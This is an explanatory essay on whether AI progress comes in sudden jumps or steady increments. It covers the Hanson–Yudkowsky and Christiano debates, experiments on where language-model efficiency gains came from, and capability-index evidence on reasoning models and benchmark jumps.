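Hanson has pointed to citations, a rough measure of how much other researchers use a paper, as evidence of how unevenly research gains are distributed. Filippo Radicchi, Santo Fortunato and Claudio Castellano found in 2008 that citations are distributed in much the same way in very different fields, after adjusting for each field's average. The distribution is close to lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the number of citations roughly follows a bell curve, with a variance of about 1.3. In such a distribution,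 the top 1 per cent of papers receive about 12 per cent of all citations, and the top 10 per cent receive about 44 per cent. A few papers therefore matter far more than most, but if AI is like other fields, one paper is unlikely to supply most of what AGI needs.

Citation counts probably understate the influence of the greatest ideas, however, because researchers stop citing an idea once everyone knows it. Hardly anyone who uses calculus cites Newton. The figures also describe a typical field over a typical period, while Yudkowsky was making a claim about one exceptional event. He objected that all of Hanson's data came from a world in which human brains did the research and the design of the brain stayed the same. He argued that an AI that could improve the mind doing the research would break the pattern. Hanson answered that this kind of reasoning relied on concepts nobody had tested on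 past cases.

Language models partly support both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson was right that a capable system would need an enormous amount of knowledge, and the leading developers have needed far more money than a small team could raise. But a short, general learning program acquired that knowledge from text, without anyone having to enter it by hand as Lenat's staff did. That is closer to what Yudkowsky expected from a few good insights.

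### Do slightly worse versions come first?

Christiano expects continuous progress. He argues that a slightly worse version of a very valuable technology is usually valuable too, so somebody will already have built and sold it. When the better version arrives, it replaces something nearly as good. On this view, moderately transformative AI comes before extremely transformative AI, and the world will have changed a great deal by the time the second appears.

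Grace describes an economic version of the argument. If every possible project gets a little cheaper each year, then a project that is a wonderful bargain now was already a good one last year, and somebody would have done it then. So new things may be suddenly powerful, but only at great expense. She points out that nuclear weapons don't really fit this argument, even though they were hugely powerful and expensive. Nobody had considered building them a few years earlier and decided that the price was too high. Most physicists did not think they were possible.

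This shows that Christiano's argument assumes people already know a technology is possible, since only then would they build a worse version first. When a discovery reveals a new option, the first version can be much better than anything before it, even if many people were looking for easy improvements.

In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky offered the Wright brothers as a counterexample. Earlier aeroplanes did not work and made nobody any money, rather than being slightly worse products with slightly fewer customers. He also doubted that earlier AI systems would transform the economy even if they were useful, because regulation and habit would keep them out of industries such as medicine and construction. Measured economic output might then change little until machines were far more capable than people.

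Christiano replied that aviation in 1903 was a tiny field, with little money and few people in it. A small group can easily make a large advance in such a field, because most of the easy gains are still available. The Wrights' flight was a sudden success, but the first aeroplanes were not worth much. They took many years of gradual improvement to matter economically, and the Atlantic record shows how long they took to compete with ships on a long route.

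The Wright brothers flew first even though Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had far more money than they spent. The War Department gave him $50,000, and his machine fell into the Potomac nine days before they succeeded. But even Langley's budget was tiny by the standards of a major industry. AI today looks much more like the field Christiano has in mind, with rich companies that sell each model while they work on a better one. These companies are unlikely to have overlooked large, easy gains of the kind they are looking for.

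Byrnes, who expects a new paradigm based on how the brain learns, objects that simple ideas can go undiscovered long after people could have found them. Fission is a good example. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested it in 1934, and Ord calls the idea very simple in retrospect, yet physicists and chemists missed it for four years although they had the evidence. But few people worked on nuclear physics then, and even fewer had reason to think it would be useful. Most simple ideas found late come from fields like this, where little depended on finding them.

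The bomb project itself is a more troubling example for Christiano. Separating uranium was its greatest expense, and the most obvious method was to spin the uranium in centrifuges. The American, British and Soviet wartime teams all tried centrifuges and gave up. After the war, small teams made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes and existing engineering techniques. These centrifuges were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the American and Soviet wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it.

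The Manhattan Project had almost unlimited money, a clear goal and some of the best scientists in the world, yet it missed a simple fiftyfold improvement. It still built the bomb on time because it could afford to use worse methods. AI companies may be in a similar position. Most of their money goes into one family of methods, so their total spending is poor evidence of how thoroughly anyone has searched outside it.

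## Controlled experiments on where efficiency gains came from

AI researchers can rebuild an old language model, train it again and measure how much compute a newer design saves. Such experiments help show whether a decade of gains came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs 3 × 10^20 FLOP to reach a score that a new method reaches with 10^20, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3. The score is often the model's loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it has not seen.

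### Where the figure of 22,000 comes from

The best-known estimate is statistical. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected test scores for about 231 language models, most of them from published papers. They started from an established formula for how loss falls as a model gets bigger and reads more:

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. E is the loss that adding parameters or text would not remove.

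They then assumed that better methods work like extra size and extra text. They multiplied N and D by factors that grow at a steady rate each year, and searched for the rates that best fitted the scores. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months. Between 2014 and 2023, it halved a little over 14 times, falling by a factor of about 22,000.

Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and their data show no gain as large as 10,000-fold. The halving time is also very uncertain. In the conference version of the paper, they give a range of about 2 to 22 months, so efficiency could have grown anywhere from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

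The estimate is uncertain partly because compute and methods improved over the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate. The formula also treats all laboratories as equally skilled at any date. Anson Ho, the paper's first author, now thinks this may be a serious flaw. In *The Least Understood Driver of AI*, a 2026 review for Epoch AI, he discusses a critique by Parker Whitfill, who argued that differences between laboratories could bias the estimate in either direction. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

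A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute, and draw a line through them, but usually only a few models qualify. Ho gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a line through models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates a 16- to 60-fold gain per year.

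These methods are also poor at identifying which innovations mattered. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer improved efficiency by 7.2×, with a range from 3.3× to 45.7×. But they assumed that the transformer reduces loss by the same percentage in models of every size, and this assumption turned out to matter a great deal.

### Removing one innovation at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach the same loss.

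Most of the changes made little difference. A newer way of encoding word order improved efficiency by 1.44×, a newer activation function (the rule by which a unit responds to its inputs) by 1.17×, and a newer schedule for reducing the learning rate by less than 1.05×. The largest gain, 1.87×, came mainly from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range. The gains reported in papers introducing an innovation were generally larger than those measured in later comparisons.

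The small gains also overlapped. Multiplying the gains from four components predicts that the modern design would be 3.55 times as efficient as one with all four older parts, but the measured figure was 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare replacing one component at a time to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run far worse than a real Model T because the parts don't fit together, so this test would overrate the modern engine.

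They also tested an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer. Even after including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting up words and one more design change, they could account for a gain of only about 76×, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

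### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training networks of different sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. They estimated that no model could get its loss on this text below about 1.9, and looked at how the avoidable loss, the part above 1.9, fell with compute C:

LSTM: avoidable loss proportional to C^−0.067

transformer in its 2017 form: avoidable loss proportional to C^−0.089.

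The small difference between these exponents has a large effect on compute. Halving the avoidable loss takes about 2,400 times as much compute for the transformer and about 31,000 times as much for the LSTM.

The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. The gain grows as C^(0.089/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.33, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.13. At 10^15 FLOP it is about 6×. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues use 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is well below the largest training runs of the time but about 7.1 tenfold steps above 10^15:

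6 × 2.13^7.1 ≈ 1,300.

Part of this gain comes from a later correction to the balance between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times as much compute make a model about 5.4 times bigger and train it on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that this made models too big for the amount of text they were trained on. By their formula, the model should be about 2.8 times bigger and the text 3.5 times longer. The correction hardly matters at 10^20 FLOP, but it gives a gain of 3.7× at the 2023 level and about 7× at 10^23. Gundlach and colleagues therefore split the 1,300× gain into two factors, about 352× for a transformer with the old balance and 3.7× for the better balance.

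Everything else contributes 2.6×. This is the product of about 1.3× from the paper's own experiments and 2× from the literature on mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few parts of a large network for each word.

Because these gains multiply, a fair way to divide the total is to take logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition:

| Source of gain | Factor | Logarithm (base 10) | Share |
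|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Better balance of data and model size | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The transformer's share is 2.55 ÷ 3.53, or 72 per cent. Adding the correction to the balance, which also depends on scale, brings the combined share to 88 per cent.

The total of 3,360 comes from a revision of the paper, whose first version gave 6,930. It is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Gundlach and colleagues set out to explain. The real gap may be larger, because they treat 22,000 as the gain from 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues reported it for the period starting in 2014. If the compute needed halved every eight months for eleven years, the gain would be about 93,000.

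Mixture-of-experts models might explain some of the gap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the advantage of these models also grows with compute. One estimates it at 7× at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20× at only 10^20. These estimates conflict, but replacing the 2× with 7× would raise the total to nearly 12,000 and make it depend even more on scale. Gundlach and colleagues note that the newer recipes for scaling up these models fall outside the period they studied.

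### How one idea can look like years of steady progress

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses a hypothetical example to show that a statistical estimate can report improvement in methods that have not changed. In the example, AI developers switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then invent nothing else, but keep training bigger models. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025, the statistics could show methods improving by almost 40 per cent a year.

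Gundlach and colleagues calculate a similar effect for real models. Measured against LSTMs, the efficiency of modern mixture-of-experts transformers grows about 63 per cent a year. That is roughly the rate expected if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, because 4.5^0.33 is about 1.64. Measured against ordinary transformers, the same models have a constant 2× advantage, so their efficiency doesn't grow. A forecaster who extrapolates the 63 per cent could therefore correctly predict every future comparison with LSTMs even if methods never improved beyond today's.

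This probably explains why the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the gain in one study and only about 20 per cent in the other. Ho and colleagues gave the transformer a nearly fixed advantage, so they may have attributed later growth in that advantage to the passage of time. They also tried formulas in which the exponents changed, but these fitted the data about as well as the preferred one, so the data could not show which was right. When they looked for a change of pace, the only pronounced difference was between the years before and after the start of 2017, the year the transformer appeared.

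Progress at a fixed amount of compute looks much slower. Forethought, using the first version of Gundlach's paper, reports that efficiency rose 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose training runs grew with the field, doubling about every 7 months. For a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155×, doubling about every 13 months. The transformer also accounted for nearly all of the 155× gain.

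A method like this is easy to underestimate in a small test. An experimenter who compared the two networks at 10^15 FLOP would have seen a gain of about 6×, with no sign that it would exceed 1,000× at larger scales. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can even be more efficient than transformers at small scales. A search that relies on quick trials, such as AutoML-Zero, could therefore discard a method as good as the transformer.

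Small experiments can also make an idea look better than it is. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many changes that looked good at small scale but not at large scale. Developers therefore need a lot of compute to find out which ideas are good, and this may limit how fast AI systems could improve themselves.

Whether a scale-dependent idea produces a jump depends on when somebody finds it. In 2017 the largest language models were small, so the transformer's advantage emerged over years as budgets grew. Forethought imagines that nobody had thought of the transformer by 2026. Even a badly made one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM at current scales, and anyone who tried it would notice. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a hundredfold gain is equivalent to about three years of growth in compute. An equally good idea found today could have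 most of its effect within one training run.

### How much weight the reconstruction can bear

The largest networks in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. The LSTM results reach about 10^17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues had to extend their lines across about five more orders of magnitude to reach 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Over that range, a small error in a slope becomes a large error in the total.

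They tested this by making the difference between the two slopes 25 per cent larger or smaller. The total then ranges from 485× to 35,860× if the lines must still match the measured results at 10^16 FLOP, and from 17× to 2.16 million× if they need not. The narrower range is more informative, because the wider one includes lines that contradict the measurements. In every case, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

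The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Thousands of people have spent years learning how to train large transformers, but very few have tried to do the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning speed of both networks and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one, but they could not repeat years of research. One of their own tests shows how much settings can matter. When they used small batches of text, SGD (stochastic gradient descent), an older training procedure long thought unsuitable for transformers, was only 1.67 times less efficient than the usual one.

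The study by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023 and leaves out reasoning models, reinforcement learning and several changes in how companies train the largest models. Some of these changes probably matter. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million processor-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek's most effective innovations worked best at large scale, which fits the pattern in that study, but nobody has measured them in the same way.

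The experiments also can't show how sudden the invention of the transformer was. They compare an LSTM that people could have built in 2012 with a transformer from 2017, so any useful steps in between count as part of one big change. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress consists of long periods of refinement interrupted by rare changes of architecture. This reasonably describes what happened, but their data include only one such change, which is a weak basis for predicting how often others will occur.

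### Better data or better models

Ho and colleagues could not separate better methods from better training text, and Gundlach and colleagues did not compare datasets. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tried to fill this gap for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion words and pieces of words from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on far more of the internet, and its makers trained a program to pick out pages likely to improve a model. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and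 text, using between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They scored each model on ten fairly easy sets of questions, most of them multiple choice, because models trained on different texts can't be compared fairly by their loss on one text.

At 10^19 FLOP, they attribute a 12.0× gain to better data and a 3.7× gain to better recipes. They describe the two as mostly independent, since adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each collection of data accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

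This independence does not hold for compute savings. If the two gains multiplied, changing both would cut compute by about 44× (12.0 × 3.7). Patel and Han report a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. A developer who already had the 2025 data would therefore gain much less than 3.7× from the 2025 recipe. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap between gains from different parts of a transformer.

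The choice of questions also affects the result. The Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han were not surprised, because such material probably helps little with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. The ranking might be quite different on a programming test. They also split up words the same way throughout and tuned only a few settings, so they expect the true uncertainty about the recipes to be larger than their error bars.

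Even if correct, their figures do not show that research on models was unimportant. Patel and Han think its main contribution was to make very large training runs possible, by preventing failures that don't occur in small models. They compare this to the difference between a sailboat and a container ship, which may be no faster but can carry far more cargo in rough water. Experiments with small models can't measure this benefit.

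### Whether the two experiments conflict

Gundlach's study credits most of the gain to a new architecture and Patel and Han's credits most of it to data, mostly because the two experiments cover different changes. In Gundlach's, 88 per cent of the gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from the better balance of model size and text that Hoffmann's team introduced in 2022. Patel and Han's experiment excludes both changes, because it starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, and they looked for the best balance of model size and text for every combination they tested.

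The remaining gains are fairly similar. Gundlach and colleagues found a 1.33× gain from four refinements to the transformer. Patel and Han found 3.7× from a longer list of refinements over more years, using a different test and much more compute. In both experiments, the steady work on architecture and training methods produced far less than a doubling every eight months.

The data gain might be smaller in large models. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and applied five filters to it, one of which kept only 2.1 per cent of the text. They trained networks of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times. The smallest networks, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than with unfiltered text. From 330 million parameters upwards, networks did best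 on the unfiltered text if training lasted long enough.

Mohri and colleagues found that large networks, with 330 million parameters, usually performed better when the training data also included pages with all the words in random order. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, and a large enough network can apparently use this without learning bad grammar.

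Developers are unlikely to give up filtering soon. Mohri and colleagues predict that training on a whole 240-trillion-token archive would beat training on one standard filtered version only at about 10^30 FLOP, some 2,000 times the compute of the largest training runs of 2025. But the best filter may become less strict well before then. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), small training runs do best with the top 3 per cent of documents. At 10^23 FLOP, the predicted best share rises to 10 per cent for one collection and 30 per cent for another. While the transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with compute, the advantage of careful selection seems to shrink, so Patel and Han's 12.0× figure may not apply to the largest models.

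Besides filtering data, companies improve it by paying experts to write new material, and they also train small models on the output of large ones. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and took 3 per cent as much compute to train. This more than thirtyfold saving excludes the compute used to train BERT, and a developer without a large model to copy could not have achieved it. Some of the apparent progress in efficiency therefore depends on compute used earlier to train larger models.

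### What is left for small improvements

Byrnes, who had never trained a language model, tried to estimate how much progress came from anything other than the big changes. He guesses that improvements to the core learning method since 2018 have probably added less than 10× beyond the transformer, or about 30 per cent a year. He counts data, better use of hardware and the ability to handle long documents separately.

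He checked this against nanochat, a small model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could consist of

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

He chose these factors himself, so the calculation shows only that his view is consistent with the price. But it illustrates how cost can fall 600-fold when better learning methods contribute only a fivefold gain.

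Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress in algorithms was raising efficiency about 4× a year. Byrnes suspects that such figures count some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60 per cent of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and finds that the larger cluster runs at only 40 per cent. If its engineers get back to 60 per cent, they might call this a 1.5× improvement in efficiency. But an outsider who multiplies that by the growth in chips will overestimate the total gain. Byrnes admits that Amodei knows far more about training these models. Amodei may also have been counting data or other gains that outsiders can't see.

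Commenters objected that Byrnes relied on a study of very few innovations. One listed more than a dozen that DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, had used in recent models, and claimed that one of them, a new training procedure called Muon, roughly doubled efficiency on its own. A member of Gundlach's team replied that these innovations came after the period the team had studied and were probably important. The same commenter noted that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched the score of two 2023 models on a common test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as many books. Either better methods or better data could explain the difference, and nobody outside DeepMind has the material to check.

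In his review for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that both data and scale-dependent methods matter, but he doubts that they explain everything. His best guess is that training, including post-training, becomes about 10× more efficient each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the gain is between 2× and 50×. At 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, which he finds hard to believe because their designs are not so different. Yet capabilities improved over the year before his review without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than methods that need scale.

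Byrnes was mainly interested in what would happen if a new paradigm replaced language models. One possibility is that the first working version would be very inefficient and thousands of people would need years to improve it, which would give the world some warning. The other is that researchers would get close to the best possible efficiency soon after finding the basic idea, as Christiano has argued they usually do in machine learning once the hardware and data are available. Byrnes thinks the history of language models fits the second better, because the transformer brought most of the gain and later work on the learning method added less than 10×, but he calls this fairly weak evidence.

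This evidence is an even weaker guide to how quickly capabilities would rise under a new paradigm. At small scales, early transformers were nearly as efficient as modern ones, but they could do very little. They became useful after years of larger training runs, better data and new kinds of training, some of which nobody can express as a saving in compute. A new paradigm would skip those years only if it needed much less compute and data than language models do. Byrnes expects that it would, but we cannot tell from the experiments on transformers and LSTMs whether he is right.

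## Whether AI systems have improved in jumps

The experiments with transformers and LSTMs measured how much compute a method saves, but a method can save a lot of compute without giving machines any new ability. To see whether abilities have risen in jumps, we have to compare the test scores of successive AI systems.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. According to Epoch AI, most benchmarks last only one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right, so a longer record of progress has to combine several.

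### One scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines several dozen benchmarks. Most models have taken only some of these tests, but wherever the same models took two of them, their scores show which one is harder. Epoch AI uses these overlaps to place all the models and tests on one scale. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness s. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the actual scores if

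expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D))).

This is an S-shaped curve. A model scores almost nothing when its ability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, half marks when the two are equal, and nearly full marks when its ability is far above.

The size of a point is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and all other scores follow from these two. These are some of the models that have held the record, with the range of uncertainty that Epoch AI gives for each:

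| Model | Release | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 121–133 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 127–137 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 134–141 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140–148 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 147–156 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 154.7 | 152–161 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 158–170 |

Epoch AI recalculates the index as new results arrive, so a model's score can differ by a point or more between editions. GPT-4 held the record for 352 days. From then until June 2026, seventeen models held it, typically for about seven weeks each.

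### The jump in September 2024

The clearest candidate for a jump is OpenAI's release of o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. These were the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record had risen 4.2 points in about fifteen months, or 3.3 points a year. At that rate it would have reached 130.8 twelve weeks later. o1-preview scored 135.9, so the jump was

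(135.9 − 130.8) ÷ 3.3 ≈ 1.5 years of earlier progress.

This figure depends on very few models. Only three others held the record between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and GPT-4's own score could be wrong by several points. OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 121.7, four points below the March version. If we start from the June version, the trend is about 8 points a year and the jump shrinks to six months.

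A September 2026 fit by Epoch AI uses more models. Its line through the ten record-holders that were not reasoning models rises about 6.4 points a year. o1-preview scored 3.2 points above the line, which put it half a year ahead but still within the range expected for the next non-reasoning model. The full version of o1, released in December 2024, scored 8.4 points above the line, which is 1.3 years of progress and well outside that range.

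The first reasoning models were therefore between six months and a year and a half ahead of the trend. AI Impacts counts a jump as large if it equals at least ten years of progress, which at 6.4 points a year would be 64 points. That is roughly the gap between LLaMA-7B, a small model that Meta released in February 2023, and the best models of spring 2026. No new record has come close to a jump of that size.

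GPT-4 hardly stands out either, though many people remember it as a leap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* extends the index back to models from before 2023. On that version, GPT-4 scores 7.2 points above GPT-3.5, which came out a year earlier, at a time when the highest score was rising by about 8.3 points a year. Scores that old are very uncertain, but they don't show GPT-4 to be above the trend.

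### What changed with o1

Earlier models could already write out their steps when asked. OpenAI made o1 much better at this with reinforcement learning on long written reasoning. Roughly, the model tries a problem many times, and training rewards the attempts that reach the right answer, so helpful habits such as checking a result or starting again become more common. The method works best where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. It also lets a model use more compute on a hard question by writing for longer.

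In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have matched the gains from reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating the scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their pretraining compute, and used it to estimate how much GPT-4o, o1's probable predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a set of doctoral-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, their central estimate is 10×, with a range from 1× to 100×. Yet the reasoning models probably took less than 20 per cent more compute to train than their predecessors.

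The training and the longer thinking seem to contribute about equally to the gain, and because their effects multiply, each is worth roughly 3×. A developer pays for the training once, but the longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much with extended thinking as without it.

The gain was also uneven. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined. For example, they showed little improvement at guessing a photograph's location or writing fiction.

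Ho and Berg had little data and had to guess which models shared a base. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a more direct comparison. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and, less than a month later, R1, which adds reasoning training to the same base model. In the table from Epoch AI, V3 scored 133.0 after 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and R1 scored 139.7 after 3.5 × 10^24. R1 therefore scored 6.7 points higher with about 6 per cent more compute, a gain equal to roughly a year of progress at the old rate. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained without reasoning training, used about a hundred times as much compute as R1 and scored two points lower. The comparison between V3 and R1 may understate the gain, because V3's training already included some output from an earlier reasoning model.

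This is good evidence that one change of method can matter more than a great deal of spending, at least on tests of this kind. But OpenAI did not stay far ahead for long, since R1 appeared 130 days after o1-preview and scored higher. The method also combined older ideas. Researchers had known since 2022 that models solve more problems when they write out the steps, and reinforcement learning is decades old. OpenAI's achievement was to make the two work together on a large scale.

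### How much of the faster progress one idea explains

Since September 2024 the record has risen about 14 points a year, compared with about 6 for models without reasoning. This might mean that a single idea more than doubled the speed of progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight kinds of curve fit four measures of capability. Two separate lines best fit three of the measures, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Those three were a capability index, a combination of mathematics tests, and the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which the research group METR measures by how long the tasks take people. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts at an unusual programming problem and no outside tools, but that test has only about a year of data from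 before reasoning models.

Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the change of speed at 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview, with a range of uncertainty ending in August. These dates may not count against the reasoning explanation, because the analysis required the slow line and the fast line to meet, which left no room for a jump. If the record jumped in September 2024, the two lines can meet only at an earlier date. For example, the lines from the September 2026 fit would meet in February 2024 if the steeper line were extended backwards.

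A more serious problem is that models without reasoning also began to improve faster. Their record score rose from 127.6 in April 2024 to 137.6 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year. Better training data may explain some of this, and some later models may have learned from text that reasoning models wrote. Epoch AI also counts every model released after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the steeper line includes every improvement since then, whatever caused it.

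The new method also gave companies something new to spend money on. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI. This spending would have been much less useful before o1, but without it, o1's method would have achieved less. The transformer similarly needed larger training runs to show most of its advantage. The new method probably explains most of the initial jump but only part of the faster progress that followed.

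No model since o1 has made a comparable jump. Up to June 2026, none beat the previous record by more than 3.2 points, less than three months of progress at the new rate. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives it a score of 167. The trend predicted 165.3, so Astra was about six weeks ahead of it.

Dario Amodei's description of work inside AI companies fits this record. Epoch AI quotes him as writing that companies often find changes equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times, and once in a while 10 times. About thirteen 1.2× gains, compounded, equal one 10× gain. If he is right, a company that makes only small discoveries could keep up for a while, unless its rivals find a rare large one and keep it secret.

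### Why single benchmarks exaggerate jumps

Scores on individual benchmarks have risen far more abruptly than the index. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. Players have to work out both the aim and the rules, and people can solve all of the games. According to the foundation, the best AI model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September with the foundation's standard software.

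On this benchmark alone, the improvement between the two Claude models was sixtyfold. But the same two models, released 169 days apart, scored 155.0 and 161.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. That is a gain of 14 points a year, which matches the usual rate.

The S-shaped curve explains much of the difference. People who design a new benchmark choose tasks that current models fail, so scores start at the flat bottom of the curve, where a large gain in capability barely raises the score. Once models reach the steep part, ordinary progress produces huge gains in the score. Developers may also start training for the new kind of task once they have seen it.

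The same thing seems to have happened with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

We can estimate how much of this an ordinary trend would produce. On the main FrontierMath set, Epoch AI recorded 8 per cent for a model at 138.8 on the index and 19 per cent for one at 142.0. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, therefore rose about 2.7-fold over 3.15 points. Going from 5 to 97.6 per cent multiplies the odds by about 770. If Tier 4 has an equally steep curve, this takes

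3.15 × ln(770) ÷ ln(2.7) ≈ 21 points.

The highest score on the index rose by nearly 20 points over those fourteen months. On this estimate, a steady rise accounts for almost all of that increase, although two small models are a weak basis for the slope.

Both benchmarks changed somewhat in the meantime. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors affecting 42 per cent of FrontierMath problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Errors in the problems may have caused some of the early failures. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7 per cent, but it scored 99.9 per cent on the same day when it ran with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The software around a model can therefore produce a jump of 37 percentage points without any change to the model.

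### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about sudden gains before reasoning models existed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples was three-digit arithmetic. Versions of GPT-3 trained with less than about 2 × 10^22 FLOP were almost always wrong, and accuracy rose sharply above that level.

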